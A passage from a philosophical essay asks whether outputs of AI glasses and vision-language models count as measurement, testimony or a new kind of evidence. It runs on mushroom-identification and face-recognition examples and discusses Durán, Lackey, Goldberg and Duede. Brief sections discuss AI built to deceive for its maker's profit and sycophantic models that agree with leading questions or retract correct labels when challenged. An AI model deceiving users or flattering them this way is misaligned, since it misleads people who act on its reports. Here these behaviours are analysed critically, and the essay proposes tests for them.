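A forager with a ruler and a field guide measures a mushroom and identifies it in separate steps. She measures the cap as six centimetres wide, then uses the guide to infer the species. If she is unsure about the species, her measurement still stands.

Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, argues that machine learning removes this separation. She is writing about research instruments, but glasses that run neural networks are built on the same principle. A classical instrument applies a fixed rule based on physics, whereas a learned instrument gets its rule from training. The choice of photographs, their labels and the measure of error that the developers tried to minimise all become part of the measuring procedure. The inference that a person used to make after the reading now happens inside the instrument.

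Žliobaitė connects this with a standard distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from chance variation in the thing being measured. The other, which statisticians call epistemic, comes from not knowing enough, in this case about the measuring process. With a classical instrument, uncertainty limits what people may conclude from a result they already have, but she argues that with a learned instrument it also helps determine what counts as a result.

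The mushrooms can illustrate her point. Suppose the developers could not reliably separate two yellow species in their training photographs and put both under "chanterelle". The word the wearer gets then depends on the developers' uncertainty. Or suppose they were unsure how cautious the system should be and set the threshold at 0.6 when they might have set it at 0.9. The wearer would get a word for a specimen that scores 0.7, but would have got none at the higher threshold. Apart from the photograph, the wearer has nothing like the six centimetres to go back to.

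If this is right, two products that both "identify mushrooms" can differ systematically in how they do it, and a product can change after an update while its name and specifications stay the same. Calibration shows how a system performs on data like the test data, but not how it behaves on other data. Žliobaitė also doubts that explanation tools will solve this problem. Such a tool might highlight the part of the picture that led to the label "chanterelle", but this would not show whether the label is valid for someone who plans to eat the mushroom.

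Older instruments also relied on inference, so the break with them is less sharp than it first appears. Thermometers assumed that their liquid expands evenly as it warms, and the lukewarm bath showed that this could not be true of both water and mercury. But scientists could state that assumption in a sentence and test it, which nobody can do for everything a network has learned from its training photographs. Žliobaitė herself says that the uncertainty is of a familiar kind and that only its place in the process is new. The philosopher Eamon Duede goes further, arguing that deep learning is not an ordinary instrument.

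### No instrument is exact

Freiman and Miller's more general complaint against Sosa is that the perfectly reliable instrument is a fiction. No clock, not even an atomic one, ticks at a perfectly stable rate, and if one did, nobody could tell it apart from other very good clocks. According to Iizuka, it follows that if justified belief required such an instrument, someone who looked at a clock showing 1:55:06 would not be justified in believing that this was the time.

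He answers that she doesn't normally believe anything so precise. She believes it is about 1:55, or nearly two o'clock, and that belief is still true if the clock is slightly off.

This is convincing for clocks and thermometers, where a small error gives a nearby value, but a wrong name or species isn't approximately right. The wearer could believe only that the man looks like Peter Lund, which may be all she needs to decide whether to say hello. Believing that a mushroom is "a chanterelle or something that looks like one" is equally safe, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to eat it.

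Iizuka has a second proposal that helps more with labels. He suggests that people need stability from a clock face, which is not a sentence and so is neither true nor false. Stability here means a constant relation between the output and the world. People also need good reason to believe in this stability and a reliable way of turning the output into a belief. He sets his own clock ten minutes fast, reads 1:55, and knows that it is about 1:45. He could not learn the time from a clock that was sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast. Speedometers are similar, because car makers design them to show more than the true speed, as Freiman and Miller mention. A driver who knows this can allow for it.

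A wearer who has learned that her glasses label jack-o'-lanterns "chanterelle" could likewise read the word as "chanterelle or jack-o'-lantern" and look underneath for true gills, which chanterelles lack. Iizuka points out that a chatbot's many users can find and share such quirks, which nobody could do with a single human witness. But an update can make this knowledge outdated, and a vision-language model's answers may vary too much for users to learn its quirks.

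He also works out how much a user's own judgement can add when she either accepts an output or ignores it. Let a be the probability that an output is true, and b the probability that the user sorts it correctly, whether it is true or false. The probability that a belief she accepts is true is then

P(true | accepted) = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If a system is right 60% of the time and its user sorts correctly 90% of the time, the formula gives about 93%. Someone who knows nothing about fungi can only guess, so her b is 0.5 and the formula gives 60%, the same as the system alone. Iizuka treats this as a simple model and says that only experiments can show how well people filter what AI systems tell them.

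### One terrible mistake

Suppose that a face-recognition system used by forensic experts identifies suspects almost without fail, but one day places an innocent person at the scene of a crime. Its success rate barely changes. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys argued that an error this bad, however rare, can still oblige people to stop regarding the system as reliable. He concluded that reliabilism, the view that a process should be judged by how often it gets things right, is the wrong theory for neural networks.

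Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, takes the objection seriously and illustrates it with the Ariane 5 rocket. Its guidance software included modules that had worked in Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after launch, the software failed to convert a 64-bit number for horizontal velocity to 16 bits because the value was too large. The rocket went off course, began to break up and destroyed itself.

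In Durán's version of the theory, computational reliabilism, the process includes the people and practices around the software, so a high success rate is only part of the evidence. He looks for three kinds of evidence, which he calls reliability indicators: the algorithm's technical performance, the soundness of the scientific concepts and methods its makers built into it, and its acceptance by wider communities after trials and debate. Serious errors occur when an indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. He sets four conditions for deciding what to think of a system after such an error.

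1. Run the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same serious error comes back, it is almost certainly systematic. If it doesn't, the first error may have been bad luck, and the system can keep its good standing.
2. Carry an indicator over to a new setting only if the methods and standards behind it hold there too. Tests on uncovered faces stopped being a good guide when people put on surgical masks in the pandemic. In such a case users should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or the makers adapt the system, and need not give it up for good.
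3. Give up an indicator when a better one becomes available that would change what people believe about the outputs. One network supposedly distinguished criminals from other people by their faces, with about 95% accuracy. That figure came almost entirely from matching facial traits between data sets, and theories about the social and psychological sources of crime give people reason to stop relying on it.
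4. Let debate and scrutiny in the relevant community override the other indicators where necessary. A system called NarxCare flagged a patient as a drug misuser because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. None of the technical indicators covered this possibility, but doctors could have caught the error by checking her medical history.

The first condition needs adjusting for glasses. A classifier will normally produce the same label each time it receives the same photograph, so almost every mistake would count as systematic. A new photograph from another angle is a better test, and a wearer can take one in a few seconds.

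The conditions also offer her limited protection. People can use them to decide whether to keep regarding a system as reliable after somebody notices a serious error, but that does not help the first person who eats the wrong mushroom. The fourth condition comes closest to protecting her. Durán recommends checking outputs against other evidence in critical cases, and eating a wild mushroom is surely one. He does not recommend checking in all cases, since that would defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. He also concedes that his conditions will probably not cover every serious error.

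### Test records, limits and withdrawal from service

Nobody expects the buyer of a thermometer to check it against a laboratory standard, and people who treat AI glasses as an instrument can expect similarly little of a wearer. She should find out what the testing covered and treat any label outside those limits as no reading at all. If a mistake would be dangerous, she should confirm the label in some other way. After a major update, she should treat her past experience as evidence about an older device.

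Makers and regulators would have more to do. A useful test record for mushroom labels would give results for each species, including the poisonous lookalikes, in the light and at the distances at which people use the glasses. A single accuracy figure could hide the confusion that matters most. The record should also list the species the system can name, so that a forager knows when hers is missing. Žliobaitė warns that scores and benchmarks can come to replace judgement, so somebody has to decide whether a given result is good enough for people who will eat what they find, and be ready to defend that decision.

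Recalibration would mean testing every new version of the model on the same expert-identified specimens before release. The testers should keep those specimens out of the training data, or the results will overstate the model's accuracy. If a new version does worse on jack-o'-lanterns, the maker should hold it back even if its average accuracy has improved.

Regulators should also decide in advance which errors will require suspending a function. One confirmed case of a poisonous mushroom labelled as an edible species might be enough to switch off the species labels while the maker investigates. The glasses could still read menus and magnify faces, and the labels could return once a corrected version had passed tests that included the misidentified mushroom.

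## The view that users are told

A blind man asks what is in the basket in front of him, and either a friend or an app on his phone answers, "Yellow mushrooms. They look like chanterelles." In both cases he hears a sentence, understands it and, if nothing seems odd, believes it. If the friend's answer can give him knowledge by testimony, it seems arbitrary to deny that the app's answer can.

He needs only English, not a scale or a technique, so "reading an instrument" describes his situation rather badly. He takes "look like" as a sign of caution, as he would from the friend, and he can ask whether the mushrooms have gills. The woman on the woodland path gets a single word, but she reads it as short for "this is a chanterelle", a sentence that is either true or false. Freiman and Miller argued in 2020 that machine assertion differs from human assertion because developers script it in advance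 for one context. That difference has shrunk now that vision-language models answer open questions about almost any scene.

People also believe such sentences without much thought. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, gives the example of hearing from a car's navigation voice that road number 31 is closed, and coming to believe it.

### Two beliefs that seem alike to the hearer

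Christopher Green has given the most direct argument for counting machine output as testimony. In *The Epistemic Parity of Testimony, Memory, and Perception* (2006), he argued that these three sources justify beliefs in structurally the same way. To show this, he turned examples of one source into examples of another. If little people operated your eyes and sent you messages in the form of visual sensations, your perceptual beliefs would rest on testimony, but the explanation of why they are justified would have the same structure as before. Conversely, you could treat a human speaker as a kind of telescope, through which facts about the world reach you by a complicated route.

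Green also wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on testimony, which applies the idea to machines. In his example, a credit card company uses a computer-generated voice to phone a customer about suspicious activity on her account. Green thinks she clearly gains knowledge. He proposes that two beliefs belong in the same category if they have the same epistemic status and the same content, come from the same ability in the hearer, and feel the same to her. Her belief is the same in all four respects as the one she would have got from a human clerk. So either both beliefs are testimony-based or neither is, and the one from the machine doesn't need a separate category.

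The blind man's belief meets most of these conditions. Whether the friend or the app answers, the content is the same and he uses the same ability to understand English. The experience may differ a little, since he knows which one he asked. An opponent can grant all this and still reject Green's principle because it considers only the hearer. On this objection, the source matters too, just as a banknote's origin determines whether it is genuine, even if a perfect forgery feels the same.

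Even if the principle is right, it classifies beliefs, not devices. The customer's belief could be based on testimony even though the company's computer performed no speech act and took no responsibility. Some philosophers reject this combination because they think testimony must come from someone who performs a speech act.

### The teacher who doesn't believe her lesson

Many philosophers have held that testimony only passes knowledge along, so a hearer cannot learn from a speaker what the speaker does not know. On that view the glasses cannot pass on knowledge, because they have none. Jennifer Lackey gives the best-known counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* recounts. A creationist teacher called Stella has read the textbooks on evolution but does not believe them. She still teaches her fourth-grade class that *Homo sapiens*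 evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her, and Lackey holds that they now know this even though Stella does not.

Another of Lackey's speakers mistakes every zebra for an elephant, but she also has a pathological urge to call anything she takes for an elephant a "zebra". So when she sees a zebra, she correctly calls it one while believing it is an elephant.

Robert Audi doubts that Stella's pupils know what she tells them, because they are taking the word of someone who will deceive them when her job requires it. Other critics might say that the school board is the real testifier and Stella is its conduit. The zebra case is even less convincing, because a hearer who discovered how those reports came out true would be alarmed. A classifier could resemble the zebra case if it learned to respond to the moss around chanterelles rather than to the mushrooms. Its labels would be reliable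 in mossy woods, but a forager who found out why would probably stop using it.

Lackey concludes that a hearer depends on the reliability of what the speaker says, not on what the speaker believes. In *Reliability and knowledge in the epistemology of testimony*, she defends this view against Elizabeth Fricker, who thinks the speaker must know. If Lackey is right, the glasses' lack of beliefs is no obstacle. But she does not count devices as testifiers. Freiman quotes her view that testimonial beliefs come from persons, who have intentions, desires and motives. Her definition of testimony is broader and covers any act of communication that the speaker reasonably intends to convey some information, or that a hearer reasonably takes to convey it. The app's sentence seems to meet the second condition, provided that producing it counts as an act of communication.

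### Whether glasses can deceive

In *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots* (2020), Billy Wheeler distinguishes testifiers from instruments without appealing to belief or intention. For a reliabilist, a speaker and a sundial both give knowledge by reliably producing true beliefs, so the difference between them must lie elsewhere. Wheeler argues that only testifiers can deceive. Since engineers can design some robots to deceive, he concludes that those robots are capable of testimony.

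The Otago glasses seem to pass Wheeler's test, since a wearer shown "Unknown" in place of a match could conclude that the man was not on file. But the researchers had decided to withhold the name. When a butcher rigs his scale to deceive his customers, nobody thinks the scale is a speaker. If the test is to separate testifiers from rigged scales, it must require the device to do some of the deceiving itself.

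A vision-language model comes closer to this than a scale does. If its maker instructed it to favour the maker's own products, the model would compose a different misleading sentence for each shelf the camera recorded, although the motive would still be the maker's.

Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, revive an objection Bernard Williams made in 1973. A person can believe one thing and assert another with nothing wrong in her mind, but when a machine's output departs from the inner state that normally produces it, Williams wrote, this is "merely a case of breakdown". His point works for machines whose designers want only true outputs, but is weaker against a machine built to mislead, which is working properly when it misleads. In Williams's view, such a machine still has no beliefs, so it could mislead people without lying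 to them.

The test also creates a problem for anyone who hopes that testimony will make trust easier. Paul Faulkner argues that hearers need more support for their beliefs than perceivers do, because speakers can lie. Green answers that liars can also plant fake objects for people to see, and that a speaker might be a reliable robot with no freedom to deceive. But if Wheeler is right that deceiving is what makes a robot a testifier, a wearer who learns that her glasses are testifiers also learns that they can go wrong in a new way.

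### Giving one's word

For Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman, these arguments omit what matters most about being told something. A friend who says the ice cream shop is open does more than supply evidence. She invites her hearer to trust her and takes responsibility for the truth of what she says. On Hinchman's definition, a speaker tells a hearer something only if the hearer recognises three intentions in the speaker's assertion:

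1. that the hearer gain a reason to believe it;
2. that the hearer recognise this first intention;
3. that the hearer gain the reason directly from recognising it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts an assurance with a fingerprint. A print left at the shop is evidence that somebody was there whether or not he wanted to leave it, while an assurance supports a belief only because the speaker meant it to. The glasses mean nothing by "chanterelle", so for Moran and Hinchman the word could at most be something like the fingerprint.

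Fricker agrees that a speaker is responsible for what she tells others. She thinks the hearer takes the speaker to be someone who would not easily vouch for something without knowing it. She calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony" because they sound like a live person making statements but are not. Yet she allows that a traveller who discovers that the voice is automated may still have good grounds to believe it. On her view, then, the traveller loses no knowledge and was wrong only about how he acquired it.

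Lackey uses the case of an eavesdropper to question whether an assurance adds any justification. Your friend tells you that the shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. She knows as much about your friend as you do and is just as good at judging what people say. Only you received an assurance, but it is hard to see why your belief should be better justified than hers. A second objection is that children learn from their parents years before they can recognise intentions about other people's beliefs, which most can do only at five or six.

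The children's case shows that a hearer need not recognise the speaker's intentions, but the speaker may still need to have them, since a parent who says the stove is hot means to inform the child. Evelyn is a harder case for Moran and Hinchman, but she too relies on somebody who addressed a hearer and would have to answer for a mistake, whereas nobody has addressed the woman on the path.

Defenders of AI testimony also risk proving too much with this argument. If assurances do not help justify belief, then being told something justifies a belief only because the words are reliable, and a thermometer can be reliable too. The defenders would then need to find something else that hearers get from speakers but not from instruments.

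### A speaker and a clock

Sanford Goldberg thinks that relying on what a person says differs from relying on a clock or a computer. When somebody believes what a friend says, Goldberg counts the friend's thinking as part of the process that produced the belief. Suppose two friends both say "chanterelle", one after examining the underside of the mushroom and the other on a guess. The hearer treats both answers the same way, but on Goldberg's account the belief-forming process is worse in the second case because it includes the friend's guess. He doesn't extend the process to the workings of a clock. He treats those as part of the hearer's surroundings and assesses only how she relies on the clock.

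According to Freiman, Goldberg's reason is that a testifier must be someone others can assess as rational and responsible. Goldberg writes that when a computer gives false information, "we will blame the programmer", or our own use of the program, and not the computer.

A reliabilist may ask why blame matters. A careless guess and a faulty sensor both make a false belief more likely, so perhaps both should count as part of the process that forms the belief. The case for treating glasses this way is stronger than the case for clocks, because a classifier does the sorting that a friend's judgement would otherwise do. But Goldberg's distinction still captures who can be at fault, which error rates leave out. The friend was at fault for guessing, whereas if the glasses show the wrong word, only the people who built or used them can be at fault.

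Stephen Wright makes a similar distinction in reply to Sosa, who explains knowledge from both instruments and testimony by reliability. Wright argues that people can take attitudes to other people that they cannot coherently take to instruments. He concludes that testimony can offer a kind of justification that instruments cannot, so reliability does not fully explain it. Trust, as Annette Baier describes it, is an example of such an attitude, because a friend we trust can betray us, while a device we rely on can only disappoint us.

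According to Álvarez and Espinosa, Faulkner describes this trust more exactly as depending on a speaker and expecting that dependence to move the speaker to be honest. The blind man may expect his friend to look harder at the mushrooms because the blind man is going to eat them. An app might also produce a more careful answer once he says he plans to eat them, since warnings tend to follow such remarks in its training text. Faulkner would not call the man's dependence on the app trust unless it gave the app a reason to be careful, and nothing suggests that it does.

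Ganapini (2021), in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots (Research Summary)*, describes Wheeler's suggested way round this. If people come to treat robots as honest or deceitful, robots will in practice have become part of the relationships on which testimony depends. This would not satisfy Wright, because he asks whether such attitudes make sense, and people can have attitudes towards machines that don't, as when they swear at printers.

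### Testimony or evidence

*The Inconsistency Critique* (January 2026) applied Edward Craig's distinction between a mere source of information and an informant to what AI systems output about their own inner states. We check whether a thermometer is calibrated, but with an informant we also ask about sincerity, challenge what we hear, and treat a retraction as meaningful. The paper observes that people engage with AI systems as they would with informants, and argues that this implicitly commits them to treating the outputs as testimony. Users also challenge AI descriptions of scenes, so the argument is a problem for someone who questions her glasses like a witness but denies that they can testify. She could respond by accepting that they can testify or by changing how she treats them.

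In *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, Weng Hong (2026) defends "technological testimony" outright, using what the paper calls a "deceptive argument" to show that philosophers don't need Freiman's "quasi-testimony", a category between speakers and instruments. Weng Hong accepts that treating AI output as testimony would create problems and looks for norms to deal with them.

Opponents can reply that AI output can be useful evidence without being testimony. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model draws on people's testimony but lacks the standing of a testifier, because no speaker takes responsibility in the exchange. The human origin of the training text supports an output only if people's corrections survive training. The paper predicts that models will preserve the general patterns of a practice better than who made a claim or what later undermined it.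 For example, a model trained on a foragers' forum might reproduce the members' confident naming of mushrooms but lose the post in which one of them admitted a mistake.

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asks when a model's statements about its own mind are evidence for what they report. She applies two conditions from the philosophy of testimony, reference and causation, and concludes that a trained denial of consciousness is no more admissible than a trained affirmation. A model's reports of a scene can better meet both conditions. The word "chanterelle" can refer to the mushrooms in view, and light from those mushrooms helped cause the model to use it. If the model mentions a knife in the basket only because baskets of mushrooms often contain one, that part of the report fails the causal condition.

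Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes keeping the existing definition of testimony. He argues that present AI systems are probably not testifiers, but that philosophers can model them as if they were, much as scientists reason from analogies. The inferences hold only where the resemblance is relevant. A wearer could infer that a system that is a good source on one subject may be a poor one on another, because people and models are both unevenly competent, but she could not infer that it will be careful in order to protect its reputation.

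This seems the most useful position for the systems now on sale. It keeps what the comparison with a friend gets right without requiring a speaker inside the glasses, and it leaves open whether there is a speaker somewhere else.

### The word of people who never saw the basket

Perhaps the wearer does hear from people, and the glasses only pass on what they said. When a spokesperson announces a company's decision, the company has announced it. Some philosophers think that talking devices can similarly make assertions on behalf of whoever designed or deployed them. The designer or deployer would then be the responsible speaker that Moran and Fricker require, but would never have seen the basket.

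An annotator who labelled a photograph "chanterelle" made a claim about the mushroom in that photograph. Her label does not refer to the mushrooms in the man's basket, and they did not cause it, so on Šekrst's conditions it is not evidence about them. She may not have known what product her labels were for. Her contribution is more like an entry in a field guide. The guide's author has not seen the reader's basket either, but she can testify that mushrooms with a certain look are chanterelles, and the reader then checks whether his mushrooms match. With glasses, the classifier does this matching, and it applies a rule that training extracted from thousands of separate labels. No annotator stated that rule, and some might reject it.

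A name on file is different, because whoever typed "Peter Lund" beside a photograph made a claim about the man in it. A wearer at Otago who read a participant's own description learned what that participant had chosen to tell people, as she might from a name badge. Café staff who registered fictional details gave false testimony, with the researchers' permission. The system still had to match the face to the file, and a mismatch would attach one person's honest description to someone else.

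An app that recognises only the faces its owner has taught it is an odder case. When such an app names a blind woman's husband, it passes on her own earlier testimony. Green suggests that memory, too, resembles testimony from one's earlier self.

The makers are more plausibly telling the wearer something than the annotators are. A company can tell people about particular things that none of its staff have seen. When an automatic voice announces that the 10:15 will leave from platform 4, perhaps no employee has thought about that train, but passengers still reasonably take the railway to have told them. The railway built the system so that passengers would act on its announcements, and it takes responsibility for them in advance. Fricker is right that the voice is not a person making a statement, but the railway may still have given passengers its word. The school board in the reply to Lackey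 is a similar speaker, except that it has a view about evolution, while no one at the glasses company has a view about the basket.

A maker could vouch for species labels as the railway vouches for its announcements. It would have to say which labels it vouches for and in what conditions, and accept that it was wrong whenever one of those labels was. If it tells buyers not to rely on the labels, it hasn't vouched for them, and a buyer who relies on them anyway can't say that the maker told her the species. The maker might instead vouch only for a rate, such as 98 correct labels in 100. That would be testimony about the system, and the buyer would have to work out what it implied about this mushroom, as she would with an instrument.

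In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) explain why such a commitment matters. Following Robert Brandom, they treat assertion as an action that only a moral agent can perform. If nobody is responsible for an AI's output, nobody has testified, and the output lacks the support that a person's word would give it. They also worry that AI may prevent people from attributing testimony to the humans who should answer for it. A guide who reads "chanterelle" from his glasses to a group of foragers has told them that the mushroom is a chanterelle, even if he later protests that he was only reading the display. Whether he is legally liable is a separate question.

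### Trusting and questioning the source

Anti-reductionists hold that a traveller may believe a stranger's directions without first investigating the stranger. Whether she may believe an unfamiliar app in the same way depends on why she may believe the stranger. Reid thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe one another. Tyler Burge argued that an intelligible sentence presented as true appears to come from a rational source, and that reason is a guide to truth. Neither explanation clearly covers a sentence that a model generates. Rational people wrote the text the model was trained on, but their reasons for what they wrote concerned scenes other than the one the model is describing.

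Lackey uses an example that fits a new app better than the stranger does. Aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The reader has no reason to doubt or trust the report, and Lackey thinks believing it would be irrational.

So users of AI reports should have some positive reason for trust, even if hearers of human testimony do not need one. Such a reason is often easy to get. James Van Cleve, defending reductionism about human testimony, points to thousands of small confirmations, such as finding beer in the fridge after someone told him it was there. A blind man can confirm many of an app's reports in the same way, by opening a tin or touching a chair, but not a report that a mushroom is safe.

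Many philosophers on both sides also expect a hearer to stay alert for signs of trouble. Goldberg describes a man who always says the Yankees won. He looks his hearer in the eye when he has read the result, but not when he is engaging in wishful thinking. A hearer who responds to this difference can learn from him even though he is unreliable. A one-word label gives no such sign. Hedges from a vision-language model could provide one, but only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong.

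Doubts about a speaker's competence differ from doubts about sincerity. The friend at the table might not know his mushrooms, or he might know them well and be trying to sell them. For glasses, doubts about competence call for test results on the relevant species, while doubts about sincerity concern the people who decide what the system displays. A wearer may reasonably want to know whether the maker earns money from certain answers, and whether "Unknown" can mean that someone has withheld a name.

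Language models are also prone to sycophancy, a fault that falls between the two. Bell lists it among the reasons to ask when relying on these models is justified. A man who asks "These are chanterelles, aren't they?" may get a yes, when a neutral question would have drawn a less certain answer. Nobody has lied to him, and a test that used only neutral questions would miss the problem. Testers should therefore pair each photograph with leading questions in both directions.

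The comparison with testimony also supports a right to question the source. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, derive this requirement from philosophical accounts of trustworthy speakers, without attributing beliefs or intentions to AI systems. They focus mainly on professionals in high-stakes work, who they argue should be able to inspect, question and contest an output. They add that a system should tell users what to do about its limits, and should keep signalling those limits when users ask it to confirm an answer. For example, a mushroom identification app could list the features visible in the photograph, warn that the underside is not shown, and ask for another picture.

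Being able to question an app about its labels is of little use if its answers are unreliable too. A friend who withdraws "chanterelle" after a question about the gills has probably thought again, but an app might withdraw it whenever a user types "are you sure?", whether the label was right or wrong. Testers can check for this by challenging a sample of correct and incorrect labels in the same words and counting how many of each the app withdraws.

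## The view that AI reports need a category of their own

When the glasses display "angry", the woman on the path doesn't see anger in the word. Nobody has calibrated the system against a standard of anger, and perhaps nobody has told her anything. If she is still justified in believing the word, her justification may be of a kind philosophers haven't described yet.

Duede (2022) gives the fullest argument for this conclusion in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*. He accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning models, which are neural networks with many layers, and asks what justifies this reliance. He considers the models' past success, the grounds people have for trusting instruments, and their grounds for trusting experts, and concludes that none of these justifies it.

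### A good record is not enough

According to Duede, scientists look at how a particular model performs on examples that its developers kept out of training, rather than at the record of deep learning as a whole. Nobody can count the failed attempts to train a model, and one model's failure is weak evidence about another.

He has two objections to relying on this alone. First, training can produce many models that do equally well on the test but behave differently in use, and developers struggle to weed out the bad ones because they can't read the rule each has learned. Second, in some kinds of data, unusual events are so varied that one or another turns up fairly often. A test set might include wet mushrooms and mushrooms in deep shade but omit one half eaten by a slug and thousands of other oddities that foragers will eventually see.

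The network that supposedly recognised criminals by their faces shows another way a high score can mislead. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) reports that its makers, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, used about 1,850 ID photographs. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about as good as guessing. This suggests that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still denies that anyone was justified in judging from a person's face that they were a criminal. The network's ability to sort the photographs did not show that it was detecting criminality.

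Test results still have value. Testers who followed foragers for a whole season would meet many of the odd cases, and their results would be much better evidence than a score on stored photographs. Duede argues only that a good score can't justify reliance by itself.

### Whether the scene causes the word

A Geiger counter also has a good record, but people have a further reason to trust it. The device contains a gas with an electric field across it. A particle of radiation frees an electron, which frees others, until the charge is large enough to detect. Duede calls such devices physically mediated. Their users need good reason to believe that a reliable, continuous physical process connects the device with what it detects. Once they have learned the device's limits, the result is, in Duede's phrase, "out of our hands". They need not understand the process. Seventeenth-century astronomers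 did not know how their lenses magnified, and alchemists used litmus long before anybody had the concept of pH.

He argues that deep learning models are different because no direct causal connection to the world mediates their output. A trained model is a mathematical function that a person could calculate on paper, given enough time.

This is hard to accept for a live camera feed. Light from the man's face reaches the sensor, and the sensor's numbers, together with the model's fixed parameters, determine the output. If he had smiled, the numbers would have been different, and the word probably would have been too. Doing the calculation on paper would not break this causal chain, as long as the numbers came from the sensor. A digital thermometer works similarly. The electrical resistance of its probe changes with temperature, and a chip uses a stored formula to convert the resistance into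 degrees. Anyone could do that conversion on paper, but nobody concludes from this that the thermometer has no causal link to the patient. Duede's claim is more plausible for a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure from a written sequence, without the protein itself ever acting on a sensor.

Duede could make a better version of the claim. The scene causes the classifier to output "angry", but it doesn't follow that the man's anger does. A Geiger counter is designed so that little besides radiation can set off the charge. Training a classifier finds some pattern in the light that tends to accompany the label "angry", and nobody knows exactly what the pattern is. It might be a scowl, a heavy brow or the glare of a low sun. A classifier's limits are also harder to establish. A mercury thermometer responds mainly to temperature, which can only rise or fall, so its maker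 can test it across the whole range. Photographs differ in too many ways for a classifier's maker to test it across all the variation.

A causal link also leaves open what a learned device measures. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, imagines two thermometers that have each learned from data how to convert a sensor's signal into degrees. Both pass the usual accuracy tests, but they disagree by an amount that varies with the temperature. Both respond to the air, yet this pattern of disagreement undermines the claim that either reliably measures temperature. She therefore proposes a further requirement, measurement stability. Take any two models, m₁ and m₂, that the same training procedure could have produced, and give them the same observation o. In simplified form, the requirement is that

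m₁(o) ≈ m₂(o)

in every setting where the quantity is supposed to stay the same.

A system's scores are calibrated when they match how often it is right, but calibration does not guarantee that a face would get a similar score if the system were trained again. Two systems could each be right 71% of the time when they give a score of 0.71, yet one could score this man's face 0.71 for "angry" and the other 0.30. A maker can check for such disagreements by training the model several times and comparing the scores for the same faces. Agreement would be reassuring, though every version might have learned to detect scowls rather than anger.

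### Known principles and good reasons

Scientists trust computer simulations, although simulations do not depend on a physical link with their subject. A program that simulates a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) has to approximate, because nobody can solve the equations exactly. Scientists don't check every step, but mathematicians know why the method of approximation works and when it fails. Duede contrasts this with a program that guesses the pendulum's position at random. Even if it guessed correctly, nobody would be in a position to know that it had.

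Developers of a neural network know all of its arithmetic, but they don't know what general principles, if any, the arithmetic applies, so they can't say when those principles hold. The explanation tools that Duede reviewed in 2022 estimate how a small change to a particular input would change the output, which falls well short of a general rule. He saw no good reason to assume that a network contains such a rule in a form people could understand. If researchers found one, they could assess the network in much the same way as they assess a simulation.

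Experts, finally, are reliable because they have good reasons for what they claim. A physicist can believe a mathematician's theorem without following the proof, because the mathematician is respected and reviewers have checked it. But somebody must be able to assess the proof. Duede is willing to suppose that a deep learning model has reasons for its outputs. Even then, nobody can examine those reasons, so trusting the model the way the physicist trusts the mathematician is not justified.

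This requirement is too strict for experts whose skill is recognition. An experienced forager may recognize a chanterelle at a glance but explain poorly how she does it, and her companions rely on her because she has nearly always been right. Duede could answer that another expert can examine the mushroom and supply the missing reasons, but that expert could do the same for a mushroom that the glasses had labelled.

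Duede concludes that deep learning needs a new account of reliability. As a start, he points to researchers who apply the methods of observation and experiment to the models themselves. He argues by elimination, but even if each familiar ground for reliability fails alone, a causal link, a long record in the field and experts who can check the results might be enough together.

The new account would also matter less often than it seems. Duede's *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) distinguishes outputs that scientists treat as findings from those they use as leads. If researchers establish a result by other means, it doesn't matter that they can't explain how the model produced it. A forager who reads "chanterelle" and then identifies the mushroom with a field guide is using the output as a lead, while a wearer who reads "angry" and walks away from the man is treating it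 as a finding.

### Devices that nobody in the room can explain

Reliabilists reply to Duede that people rely on lifts, phones and hospital scanners without being able to explain them, and are usually right to. Durán contrasts two views of when a person may believe an algorithm's output. On the first, somebody has to show how the algorithm reached the output, and the believer needs reasons to accept that account. On the second, which is Durán's own, it is enough that a reliable algorithm produced the output. By "reliable" he means that the algorithm tends to give true outputs, not just that it has given them so far.

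He compares classifiers to a microscope. People have grounds for calling a microscope reliable because its makers used the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking for, and other scientists can accept or reject what those users report. None of this requires a biologist to trace the light through the lenses. If the same is true of classifiers, AI reports belong in the same category as microscope images, and the new category is unnecessary.

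Duede had remarked in a footnote that no established theory gives reasons to believe a network is reliable without appealing to its internal logic or relying on test accuracy alone. Durán's theory is meant to fill that gap. It is weakest in its appeal to the laws of optics, because no comparable body of theory explains why a classifier's label should match the mushroom. *Grounds for trust* (2019), an earlier statement of the theory, dealt mainly with simulations, which do rest on known principles.

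But the astronomers Duede describes had no adequate theory of optics either. They could check a telescope by pointing it at a distant tower and then walking over to the tower. People can check names and species labels in a similar way, by asking the man or consulting a mycologist, so the reliabilist reply is fairly convincing for those. It is less convincing for "angry", because an angry man may deny being angry and a calm one may look furious.

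*Of opaque oracles* also denies that opaque AI poses a new problem, in reply to the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen. She argued that scientists usually handle opacity by trusting colleagues who understand what they themselves do not, but that nobody understands everything a network picks up in training. The paper offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample from scientific practice.

### "Angry", spoken and scored

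Other proposals begin with the form of the output. Suppose an assistant says "he's angry" into the woman's ear, and another product shows her "angry 0.71" beside the same face. The same network could produce both outputs.

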